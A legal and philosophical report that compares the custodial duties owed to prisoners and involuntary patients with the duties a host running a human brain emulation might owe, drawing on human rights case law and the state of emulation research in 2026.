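# Custodial duties toward detainees and involuntary patients as a model for the duties of brain-emulation hosts

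## Brain emulations, their hosts and the law of custody

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's mental functions. Here the brain is human unless stated otherwise. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but if somebody did, and the result were a person, that person would exist on machines that someone else controls. Prisoners and *involuntary patients*, people legally compelled to stay in psychiatric care, are already in a comparable position, since they cannot go and find a doctor or leave a burning room. Over several decades, human rights courts have established that those in charge of prisons and closed wards must protect the people inside, provide for them and explain any harm they suffer. It is still unclear how much of that law would apply to whoever runs an emulation.

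An emulation's *host* is whoever controls the hardware and software on which it runs, such as a company, a hospital or perhaps one person. A *custodian* is a person or body that holds another under its control, as a prison or a closed ward does. This report uses separate terms because it is disputed whether a host is a kind of custodian.

### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the usual description of brain emulation, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and write a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation matches outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes that produce them.

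Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulation and emulation formally. They treat a system as a state x that changes step by step under an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and gives an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if it produces the same output (within a tolerance) from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original for long, as this strict definition requires. They therefore suggest a looser definition, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

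*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. By this standard, a chatbot trained on a dead man's letters is not an emulation, and the discussion below does not cover it.

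### What a host can do to an emulation

In the design that Sandberg and Bostrom sketch, the brain model is connected to a simulated body and environment. The body simulator turns the model's motor signals into movement and sends back sensations, while the environment simulator supplies the surroundings and the link to the outside world. A layer of management software above these allocates computing resources, collects diagnostic data and handles backups and encryption. The host has most of its power over an emulation through this software.

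The host decides when the emulation starts and when it pauses. It also decides how fast the emulation runs, which calls for a definition. The *speed factor* is the subjective time that passes for an emulation divided by clock time outside, so that

subjective time = speed factor × clock time.

An emulation with a speed factor of 1 lives at the ordinary pace, and one with a factor of 0 is paused. If an emulation runs at a factor of 100 and a technician leaves a painful fault unrepaired for an eight-hour night, the emulation lives through 800 hours of it, more than a month. At a factor of 0.01, it experiences a year outside as less than four days. If its simulated surroundings slowed down with it, it would not notice the change unless it could see an outside clock. Gizmodo, reporting on Sandberg's thinking, described this as a question of "time-rate rights", or whether an emulation may insist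 on living in real time so that it can keep up with everyone else.

Other powers depend on *checkpoints*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an emulation's complete state at one moment, from which the host can restart it. Suppose the host saves a checkpoint at noon and lets the emulation run until six. If the host then stops the emulation and restores the checkpoint, six hours of experience are lost, along with any memory of what the host did during that time. If it instead starts the checkpoint on a second machine and leaves the first running, there are two emulations with the same past up to noon. Deletion can also be partial or complete, since the host can erase the running emulation and keep the checkpoint, or erase both.

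A host could also edit an emulation by altering its stored memories or feeding signals directly into the brain model, as with the simulated drugs that Sandberg and Bostrom mention. It could isolate an emulation by closing the environment simulator's link to the outside or by shutting off the emulation's senses altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which sensory or motor deprivation damaged people's thinking and perception within a few days. If an emulation reacted as those volunteers did, three subjective days of deprivation at a speed factor of 100 would take 43 minutes of clock time.

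A prison can lock someone in a bare cell, and a ward can medicate a patient by force, but neither can pause a person or restore last week's version of him, as the host of a brain emulation can. Any extension of custody law to hosts has to account for this difference as well as the similarities.

### The technology in late 2026

No emulation of a human or mouse brain exists. Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed work on five species, describe current models as severely short of data. Fitting a model requires both a wiring diagram and recordings of neural activity, preferably from the same individual, and such paired datasets are exceptionally rare. A wiring diagram alone leaves many parameters undetermined, and passive recordings often do too, so Zanichelli and colleagues call for experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at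 once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching human scale, but with simplified neurons and without any individual's complete wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates on its companion site that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaflops (10<sup>19</sup> operations a second). In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, compared the requirement to an entire data centre devoted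 to the task. Early human emulations, at least, would not own the machine they ran on in the way a person has a body, and would need an institution to host them.

In early 2026, Michael Andregg, the chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes this claim. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 highly simplified neurons and some 50 million connections, to an existing virtual body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few output neurons set steering and speed, and the resulting movement changes what the fly senses. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

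Much of the behaviour comes from elsewhere, however. Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs, and the team set by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body. Vision had little influence on what the fly did, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon Systems itself warns that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

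Critics focused on this weakness. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, then walking is weak evidence of whose brain the model reproduces. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might do as well, and Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the model was not a full copy of a fly. (Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, which discloses that he holds equity in Eon.) The peer reviewers of Brunton's preprint, *The digital sphinx*, agreed that the "uploading" claim deserved a challenge, but they faulted the preprint for suggesting, without testing it, that a random network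 could replace the worm's wiring. The Transmitter says Eon trained its fly with deep reinforcement learning, while Eon describes only imitation-trained controllers. The objection holds on either account, since a trained component sits between the brain model and the legs.

A newer wiring diagram prompted a wave of demonstrations in September 2026, including a virtual fly playing a video game. The diagram covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons by Tom's Hardware's count. Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring diagram shows the number of connections between neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those connections or the electrical properties of each cell. In his view, closing the full loop from sensation to movement in an intact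 wiring diagram is still a research problem.

Forecasts for brain emulation differ widely. Eon aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for a full fly or zebrafish brain and a few decades for a human one. There is also no agreed test of success. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, responded to the Eon episode by calling for careful definitions and validation standards. Until such standards exist, a host could not readily prove that it was running a human emulation, and others would find it just as hard to refute a host's denial.

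### The courts and the kinds of obligation

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe under the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty. Individuals can apply to the court once they have exhausted the remedies in their own country, and a state that loses a case must comply with the judgment. The court's large and detailed case law on deaths and injuries in prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals supplies much of the material for the comparison with hosts.

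The Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica, does similar work under the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, for some twenty states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Individuals cannot bring cases there themselves; a state or the Inter-American Commission must do so. The court calls the state's special responsibility toward the people it detains a *guarantor position*.

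The UN Human Rights Committee consists of eighteen independent experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 and examine complaints against states that have accepted that procedure. Its conclusions are authoritative but not binding like a court's judgment. Unlike the European Convention, the Covenant has an article requiring states to treat everyone deprived of liberty with humanity.

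American courts read the United States Constitution mainly as a set of limits on government, and the Supreme Court has refused to find in it a general duty to protect people from private violence. Even so, the Court accepts that the government owes duties of care to prisoners and committed patients because it holds them in custody.

A *negative obligation* is a duty to refrain from harm, such as a guard's duty not to beat a prisoner. A *positive obligation* is a duty to act, such as a prison's duty to fetch a doctor. There are several kinds of positive obligation, and a suicide in prison can engage all of them. The *operational duty* requires staff who know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to a particular prisoner to take reasonable steps to avert it. The *systemic duty* applies even when no one is known to be at risk, and requires rules, staff, training and supervision that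 make such a death unlikely. The *procedural obligation* requires an effective and independent investigation after a death. Under a rule of proof, the courts also presume the custodian responsible for any harm in custody that it does not convincingly explain.

The distinction between refraining and acting is less clear for a host than for a prison. An emulation runs only while somebody supplies power and replaces failed parts, so a host that leaves it alone will eventually let it stop. If hosts had only negative obligations, an emulation could die without anyone breaching a duty. Human rights treaties are also difficult to apply to hosts, because the treaties bind states and the most likely hosts are private.

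### The emulation as a person

The comparison with custody works only if there is somebody to protect. Although nobody has shown it, we assume from here on that an emulation is a person with human interests, who can suffer, needs company and has a stake in continuing to live.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports Tyler Bancroft's argument that a simulated brain might be conscious. The argument assumes that consciousness is a product of the brain. It adds that brain cells are physical systems, that mathematics can describe physical systems to any desired precision, and that computers can solve the equations. Eric Mandelbaum objects that consciousness may depend on the material of neurons, for example on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, an emulation that reproduced the brain's functions in the wrong material might have no experience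 at all. The dispute is over whether function is enough for consciousness. A convincing conversation with an emulation would not settle it, since both sides expect a good emulation to talk like its original.

*Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes that emulations work, are conscious and keep the personal identity of the original, even when several run at once. On the custody model, a host's duties would not depend on whether the emulation is the same person as the brain's donor, just as a prison owes food and medical care to an inmate with total amnesia, whoever he used to be. On the separate question of legal status, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013) considers what granting personhood rights to emulated humans would imply, but no court has ruled on an emulation.

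The literature often notes that emulations would depend on their hosts. Chomanski borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something necessary to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. A prisoner who needs insulin fits this definition, and so does an emulation that needs processor time. B is less vulnerable when there are more independent suppliers, when the thing needed matters less, or when the supplier has less discretion. Sandberg had already observed that anyone with access to the system could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation, and Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, liken a maker's obligations to those of a parent or a god. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains,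 notes the danger of having one's mind run on a system whose controller does not have one's best interests at heart. A JURIST legal commentary (2021) on the television series *Upload* describes uploaded minds who work without legal recourse under threat of deletion.

None of these works draws on the law of detention. Chomanski considers child protection, research ethics boards and animal welfare statutes as models, but has doubts about each. A limited search found no published work that develops the comparison with prisoners or involuntary patients. The duties owed to human detainees are settled law only where courts have settled them, and the writings on emulations are published argument. Extending those duties to emulation hosts is original inference, unsupported by any court or earlier author.

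## Why control over a person creates duties

Courts impose duties on prisons and closed wards because of what confinement does to the people inside. Being in danger is not enough on its own to give someone a claim on the state. Four effects of confinement recur in the courts' reasoning. Judges tend to combine them in a sentence or two, but an emulation might suffer some without the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

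A confined person cannot deal with trouble himself or go to someone who can. A man with chest pains can normally drive to a hospital, call a neighbour or try a second doctor, but he can do none of these in a cell. A North Carolina court reasoned in 1926 that the public should therefore care for a prisoner, who cannot care for himself because he has lost his liberty. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the line again in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989).

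He also depends on a single supplier. This differs somewhat from helplessness, since a shipwrecked sailor is helpless but depends on nobody in particular. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), a prisoner's suit over his medical care, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that if the prison authorities do not treat an inmate's medical needs, those needs go unmet.

Third, a held person is exposed to the custodian's power. Staff can withhold meals, search the cell or use force. *Differentiated Approaches with Respect to Certain Groups of Persons Deprived of Liberty* (2022), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' Advisory Opinion OC-29/22, describes prison authorities as having "complete control or domination" over prisoners. Last, a held person can hardly gather evidence, because the custodian keeps the records and employs most of the witnesses. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights expects a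 state to explain how somebody who entered custody healthy came out ill.

An emulation would probably be in all four positions. But most prisoners could look after themselves before they were imprisoned, whereas an emulation has never been able to run without somebody's machine. Whether this difference matters depends on which of these effects creates the duty.

### The guarantor position

The Inter-American Court began with a much simpler reason, that the state must guarantee prisoners' life and humane treatment because it is the institution responsible for the places that hold them. The court gave this reason in two sentences of *Neira Alegría et al. v. Peru* (1995), a case about a riot in June 1986 at San Juan Bautista, a prison on the Peruvian island of El Frontón. The armed forces crushed the riot, bringing down a cell block with explosives. Three detainees, Víctor Neira Alegría and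 the brothers Edgar and William Zenteno Escobar, were never found. The court accepted that Peru had a right and a duty to subdue the uprising, but held that it had used excessive force and violated the American Convention.

Later judgments explained why running the place should matter. In a 2004 case about a youth detention centre in Paraguay, the court described a relationship of subordination: the state regulates the inmate's life in detail and prevents him from meeting basic needs on his own. OC-29/22 repeats this reasoning in general terms. Because the authorities control prisoners so completely, and because detention by its nature stops people from providing for themselves, the state has to secure the conditions of a dignified life. The duty extends to violence by other prisoners, and a state cannot plead economic hardship to justify conditions below the international minimum. (The same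 opinion in one place calls the control "almost complete", which is more accurate.)

An advisory opinion does not decide a dispute, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights expects national authorities to follow its advice when they apply the Convention. The court confined this one to prisons and to particular groups, such as pregnant women and older people, while recognising that its considerations could apply to other forms of detention. The judges were not considering computers, but the later reasoning would fit a host far better than the 1995 version. The 1995 version depends on the state being in charge of prisons, whereas a company could also leave a person unable to provide for himself.

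The UN Human Rights Committee reached a similar position in paragraph 25 of its General Comment 36, a 2018 interpretation of the right to life. By detaining people, states take on responsibility for their lives and bodily integrity, and so owe them a "heightened duty of care". Financial or logistical problems do not reduce this duty, which also covers people in private prisons that the state has authorised. The Committee also recognises a heightened duty toward people living in state-run facilities that restrict their liberty, including psychiatric institutions, military camps, refugee camps, juvenile institutions and orphanages. This duty applies to children in orphanages even though they have not been arrested and are there because they have no one else.

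### What *DeShaney* isolates

Helplessness, dependence and control usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. *DeShaney* separates them better than any other case here. Joshua DeShaney, born in 1979, lived with his father in Winnebago County, Wisconsin. In January 1982, the county's social services department heard that the father was hitting him. A year later, a hospital found bruises and abrasions, and a juvenile court placed Joshua in the hospital's temporary custody. Within days, a team of county officials and doctors decided it had too little evidence to keep him, and he went home. A caseworker visited, noted suspicious head injuries in her files and did nothing more. In March 1984, the father beat the four-year-old into a coma and left him with permanent brain damage.

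The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. He had relied on the Due Process Clause, which forbids states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The majority found no general right to protection in the clause, but recognized an exception for people in custody. It said that the state's duty to a person in custody arises from the "limitation which it has imposed on his freedom to act on his own behalf", not from its knowledge that he is in danger or its stated intention to help him.

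Almost everything else that might ground a duty was present. The county knew about the danger and had offered help, and a small boy could neither defend himself nor leave. What it lacked was custody at the time of the injury. It had held Joshua briefly in 1983, and on the majority's reasoning it would have owed him reasonable safety during those days. Returning him ended the duty, because he was then in no worse position than if the county had never acted. (The majority allowed that by undertaking to help, the county might have acquired a duty under Wisconsin's tort law, the ordinary law of civil wrongs. It also left open whether children whom a state places in foster homes are close enough to prisoners.)

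A host cannot escape its duties to an emulation by arguing that the emulation would not run at all without a host, and so is no worse off for anything the host does. The same argument would excuse police who pull a drowning man from a river, lock him up and don't feed him, since he would have died if they had stayed ashore. The police have to feed him because they are restraining him now, even though they saved his life.

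A more serious difficulty is that the majority had in mind someone who could act for himself until the state stopped him. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that this does not describe Nicholas Romeo, the patient in the leading case on psychiatric institutions, *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982). Romeo had an IQ between 8 and 10 and had been unable to look after himself long before Pennsylvania committed him. In Brennan's view, confining Romeo mattered because it separated him from other people who might have helped. The state then had to provide that help itself, and was responsible for the result if it refused.

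Brennan's account suits emulations better than the majority's does, because a host can be the reason no one else can help an emulation even if the host didn't make it helpless. But Brennan lost, partly because he wanted to take the principle much further. He argued that Wisconsin, though it never held Joshua, had cut off his other sources of help by channelling every report of abuse to one department. One can accept Brennan's reading of *Youngberg* without accepting his argument about Wisconsin.

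### Vulnerability as a ground of duty

Political philosophers have asked the same question outside constitutional law. Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argued that our special responsibilities toward family, friends and clients come from their vulnerability to what we do, rather than from promises. His article *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* concludes that we therefore owe something to many people to whom we have never committed ourselves. The blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* explains that, in his view, our responsibility grows with the other person's dependence on our choices.

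On this view the county owed Joshua protection whether or not it had custody of him. Joan Tronto, in a review of the essay collection *Vulnerability*, calls Goodin's argument consequentialist, which helps explain the difference. If our duties depend on how badly things will go for someone when we fail to act, it makes little difference who put him in that position. A host would plainly have duties, and so would the firm that supplies its electricity and the engineer who holds the decryption key, each in proportion to how much the emulation depended on them. That seems right as ethics, but it gives a court little help in deciding whom to hold responsible.

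Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, which Chomanski borrows, is narrower than Goodin's principle and closer to what courts look for. Its conditions are a need, a sole supplier and that supplier's freedom to refuse. Chomanski treats all three as matters of degree. He counts extra suppliers only if they are independent of one another, but makes an exception for rivals, because a supplier who becomes more willing to help whenever another refuses makes the person in need safer. For an emulation, two hosts renting space in the same data centre would therefore count as little more than one.

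Graded in this way, the definition shows how custody law makes a prisoner less vulnerable without making him less dependent. He has the same needs, and only the prison can meet them, but a prison that must answer to a court for withholding medicine no longer has free discretion to withhold it. Chomanski would rather add suppliers, by giving emulations a choice of protectors.

The definition is about withholding, so it fits one of the courts' concerns poorly. A guard who beats a prisoner is not withholding anything in the ordinary sense. One could count being left alone as a need, but Chomanski has a better illustration. He imagines a child growing up with an implanted device that lets one other person change its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it by pressing a button. He thinks creating the child would be permissible if that person could be relied on always to act justly, and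 clearly wrong in a world of sadists. Among real people, who are mostly self-interested, whether it is permissible depends on what restrains the person with the controls. An emulation's host would have very similar control over the emulation.

### Comparing kinds of control

The table compares a hosted emulation with four people who depend on others. The comparison is this report's own inference. The entries for people describe ordinary cases, and those for the emulation assume the design Sandberg and Bostrom sketched.

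| | Prisoner | Involuntary patient | Ventilator patient | Tenant | Hosted emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Necessities** | Prison supplies food, water and medicine | Ward supplies them, and may treat him against his will | Staff and a machine keep him breathing | Landlord supplies the building; tenant buys the rest | Host supplies power, processing and storage |
| **Surroundings** | Prison chooses cell, light and company | Ward does the same, and may restrain him | Hospital chooses the room | Tenant mostly controls his home | Host can control everything it perceives, including its body |
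| **Communication** | Prison can read and limit letters, calls and visits | Ward can sometimes limit them | A tube may stop speech; he can often write or gesture | Landlord has no control | Every message passes through the host's system |
| **Memory** | No direct control | Some treatments impair it | Sedation can leave gaps | No control | Host can erase it by restoring a checkpoint, and perhaps edit it |
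| **Pace of time** | Prison sets the daily timetable | Sedation can dull the sense of time | Sedation can do so too | No control | Host sets the speed factor and can pause |
| **Exit** | End of sentence, or a court order | Discharge by a doctor or tribunal | He or his family can ask for a transfer | He gives notice and moves | Host must release the file, and another host must accept it |

The ventilator patient depends on others for necessities more than anyone else in the table. A prisoner can miss lunch, but the patient may die within minutes if the machine stops. Still, nobody would call the hospital his jailer, because it does not read his letters, and his family can complain or try to move him if his doctors treat him badly. A person can therefore be extremely dependent on an institution for survival without being under the other kinds of control that define custody. The tenant is the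 least dependent. If the landlord lets the boiler fail, the tenant can buy a heater, withhold rent where the law allows it, or leave.

A host's control would be close to a prison's in the first three rows, and it would have more control than any jailer over memory and the pace of time. Its control of time would also affect exit. Suppose an emulation asks a court to order its transfer and the case takes two years. At a speed factor of 100, the emulation would wait 200 subjective years for the judgment, and at 0.01 it would wait about a week. If a court can be too slow to help a prisoner, a host could make any court that slow for an emulation by running it faster.

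Prisoners also keep some means of resisting, such as shouting, refusing food, sharing information in the yard or, as at El Frontón, rioting. An emulation could refuse to cooperate only until its host restored a checkpoint from before the refusal, after which it would not remember refusing or why. Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that an emulation may have an adult's mind and remain this dependent for its whole existence. Parents also cannot reliably erase a small child's memories of what they did, as a host could with an emulation.

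Some of this control might be crude. Pausing a program is easy, but picking one memory out of a brain model would require an understanding of memory that nobody has, and an early host that tried might only do clumsy damage. A host could also use its control to protect an emulation. It could pause one in agony, keep its state intact and look for the fault, whereas switching off a ventilator kills the patient. A prison may sometimes truthfully say that it had no way to stop someone's suffering, but a host would find that much harder to claim.

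### Whether the duty comes from coercion

An opponent of the comparison could accept the whole table and deny that any of it creates a custodian's duties. On this view, those duties arise from coercion, and the state must look after a person because it chose to lock him up. A host, the opponent would say, locks nobody up. It keeps alive somebody who would otherwise not be running, much as the hospital does for the ventilator patient, and owes only what contract or ordinary care requires. *DeShaney* supports this view, since the majority located the deprivation of liberty in the state's "affirmative act" of restraint.

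Courts have found custodians in breach of their duties merely for neglecting someone. In *Estelle*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious illness as a violation of the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, even if nobody used force against him. Carelessness alone does not violate the amendment. Romeo, an involuntary patient, did not contest his commitment. He asked for safety, freedom of movement and training inside the institution, and the Court held that committed patients have a right to the services needed for their reasonable safety. The UN Human Rights Committee applied paragraph 25 to the case of Fiziyev, who was interrogated after his arrest. The state could not explain why, if he had already been badly injured during the arrest, officers had interrogated him without urgently getting him medical help.

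These cases show that a custodian can breach its duty by doing nothing. But each of these people was already confined when the neglect began, so the cases do not show that the duty can arise without coercion. The reply therefore defeats only a crude version of the objection, in which a custodian must actively abuse someone to breach its duty.

Better evidence comes from people whom nobody set out to coerce. General Comment 36 covers orphanages and refugee camps. OC-29/22 has a chapter on children who live in prison with their mothers, including their health care and food. The state convicted only the mother, and the child lives there so that the two can stay together, but the state still owes the child protection. All these places restrict liberty and the state runs them, so an opponent could still call this coercion. But coercion would then mean little more than living in a place where someone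 else decides what comes in and who goes out.

That is roughly the position of an emulation whose host can refuse to let it leave, which is why control over alternatives seems to explain what creates the duties better than coercion or dependence does. It explains why the prison and the orphanage have a custodian's duties and the ventilator ward normally does not. It also implies that not every host would have them. A host that only rented processing time to an emulation would be more like the ward, provided that the emulation was really free to move elsewhere and had agreed to the arrangement. This inference goes further than any of the cases it draws on, since the party with the duty was a state in every one.

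## When a hosted mind counts as confined

Consent and a real freedom to leave could exempt a host from a jailer's duties. European courts have considered both for decades, because Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people against arbitrary *deprivation of liberty* and judges must decide who has been deprived of it. A convict in a cell clearly has been, but the answer is much less clear for a patient who never tried to leave or a care-home resident who seemed content.

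Someone deprived of liberty can ask a court to decide quickly whether the detention is lawful, and must go free if it is not. An emulation that did not count as detained might still have a claim to safety, but would need some other legal basis for release.

### The European test

Since *Storck v. Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights has looked for three elements when deciding whether someone has been deprived of liberty: confinement in a restricted space for a material period of time, the absence of valid consent, and the direct or indirect responsibility of the state. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), two judges of the UK Supreme Court, Lord Sales and Lady Simler, stressed that confinement is a matter of degree. Judges consider whether the person can leave, how closely others control his movements, how isolated he is and whom he can see.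 The European Court found that Italy had deprived a mafioso of his liberty by keeping him on a tiny island, under constant supervision and with almost no chance of meeting anyone. By the same reasoning, an emulation could be confined even if it had a simulated city to walk around in.

The "material period of time" requirement is harder to apply to emulations, because a host can change how long a period lasts for the emulation. Judges consider a measure's effects on the person, which suggests counting subjective time, but no court has had to choose between subjective and external time.

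Private hosts raise the separate problem of state responsibility. Mental capacity law in Northern Ireland and in England and Wales defines deprivation of liberty as Article 5 does. Northern Ireland's statute adds that it does not matter whether a public authority carries out the deprivation. The European Court has been more cautious about purely private arrangements, as the Bulgarian case below shows.

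### Patients who do not resist

In July 1997, Bournewood Hospital in England admitted an autistic man known as H.L. after he became agitated and harmed himself. He could not consent or object to treatment. Staff sedated him regularly, and he never tried to leave, so they kept him as an informal patient without using their compulsory powers. If he had tried, they would have used them at once. They also kept his carers away from him for months. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the hospital had acted lawfully out of necessity.

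The European Court disagreed in *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004) and held that H.L. had been deprived of his liberty. According to Lexploria's case summary, the key factor was the staff's "complete and effective control" over his care and movements. If the same approach applied to emulations, a host could not prove that an emulation was free just by showing that it had never asked to leave. A court would want to know what the host would have done if the emulation had asked.

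Rusi Stanev asked to leave the remote care home where his guardian, a state official appointed by the Bulgarian authorities, had placed him without consulting him. According to EUbusiness, the home was some 400 kilometres from his home town and let him out only three times between 2002 and 2006, for ten days each time. The Small Places' *Mr Stanev's fine achievement* (2012) says that the director kept the identity papers he needed to travel. When he slipped away, the police picked him up and called the home, and staff brought him back.

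In *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Bulgaria had deprived Stanev of his liberty by placing him in a social care institution. He had no legal capacity, but he understood where he was and had made clear that he wanted to leave, so his guardian's signature did not count as his consent. The Mental Disability Advocacy Center, which represented Stanev, described this as the court's first finding that a social care institution had detained someone, in *Europe's highest human rights court issues landmark disability rights ruling* (2012). The court declined to say what states owe people whose families place them in care by private contract. An emulation with a commercial host is closer to their position than to Stanev's.

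*Mihailovs v. Latvia* shows how much the person's own attitude can matter. Mihailovs's wife, who was also his guardian, placed him in a care home in 2002. He could not leave or have visitors without her permission, and he went to court to try to get out. In 2010 he moved to a second home, which let him go out for periods, and when his wife proposed another move he refused because he was satisfied there. The European Court found a deprivation of liberty in the first home but not in the second, where he had tacitly agreed to stay.

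### *Cheshire West* and its reversal

The UK Supreme Court tried to reduce all this to a simple rule in 2014. *Cheshire West* concerned three people with learning disabilities who could not legally consent to their living arrangements. P, a man of 38, lived in a staffed bungalow. MIG and MEG were teenage sisters. MIG lived with a foster mother whom she called "Mummy", and MEG lived in a small residential home where staff gave her tranquillisers for anxiety. Neither sister wanted to leave, but their carers would have stopped them if they had tried.

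In the main judgment, Lady Hale adopted an "acid test" under which a person is deprived of liberty if she is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave. Comfort, kindness and lack of objection made no difference, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". The court ruled unanimously that P had been deprived of his liberty and, by four votes to three, that the sisters had too. By one estimate, over 400,000 people in the United Kingdom came to count as deprived of liberty under this test.

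The court has since abandoned the test. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a code under which people without legal capacity could consent to their care by expressing positive feelings about it, and the region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would breach Article 5. On 2 June 2026, all seven judges held that it would not, and they overruled *Cheshire West*. Sales and Simler wrote that continuous control without freedom to leave may be necessary for a deprivation of liberty but is not enough. Judges must also consider the setting, the purpose of the restrictions and whether the person is happy with them. In their view, neither sister had been deprived of her liberty. They did not decide P's case but had some sympathy with the view that he had not been deprived of his liberty either.

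The new approach has no grace period, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, says nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights because it did not determine any particular person's rights. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that had intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation".

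The disagreement is partly over what *H.L.* decided. In a passage quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *The Supreme Court's ruling in AGNI*, Lady Hale read it as rejecting the idea that people cannot be deprived of liberty if they cannot understand or object to their situation. Sales and Simler attribute the result to H.L.'s sedation and the background threat of compulsory detention. The European Court of Human Rights could still side with Lady Hale in a later case about a real patient.

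The case for the acid test is stronger for emulations than it was for MIG. One reason the judges gave for overruling the test was that people in care have other protections, such as care reviews and the rights to life, humane treatment and private life. Nobody has written such rules for emulations. The judges also wanted to respect what people say about their own lives. That is a good reason to listen to an emulation that says it is content, but a host may be able to alter the mind that makes the report.

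A host could obtain agreement without editing anything. Suppose it asks an emulation to stay and the emulation refuses. The host restores a checkpoint from just before the question and asks again in a friendlier tone. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one yes. The emulation that finally agreed would sincerely report that the host had asked once and it had said yes. Sales and Simler hold that a court should not infer consent where there is serious doubt about it, and that drugging someone into compliance points toward confinement. Under their approach, an emulation's agreement would be weak evidence of consent without a trustworthy record of every time the host had asked.

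### Protection without detention

A host might still owe the duties of a custodian even if its emulations did not legally count as detained. Melanie Rabone, who was severely depressed, entered an English hospital as a voluntary patient in April 2005 after trying to kill herself. A doctor let her go home for two days despite her mother's worries, and she hanged herself the day after she left. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held that the hospital had owed her the operational duty to protect her life and had breached it.

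Lord Dyson, who gave the main judgment, thought she was much closer to a detained psychiatric patient than to someone in hospital for a physical illness, to whom the state does not generally owe this duty. She was extremely vulnerable, the hospital had taken responsibility for her, and staff could and should have used their compulsory powers if she had insisted on leaving.

The European Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges, took a similar view in *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019). The applicant's son had entered a psychiatric hospital in Coimbra voluntarily after a suicide attempt. Later that month he walked out unnoticed and jumped in front of a train. The judges held that hospitals must take reasonable steps to protect voluntary as well as involuntary patients from a real and immediate risk of suicide, though they might scrutinise a hospital more strictly when a court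 had ordered the patient's admission. They found that Portugal had not breached this duty, because staff had no reason to know of an immediate risk in the days before he died. (Portugal did breach its procedural obligation, since the domestic proceedings took more than eleven years.)

The Grand Chamber also said that hospitals should reduce the chances of self-harm "without infringing personal autonomy", and Sales and Simler relied on this passage in 2026. A hospital that locks every door to prevent suicides may therefore wrong its patients even if it keeps them safe. A host that refused to let its customers leave, arguing that other hosts were less secure, would face the same objection.

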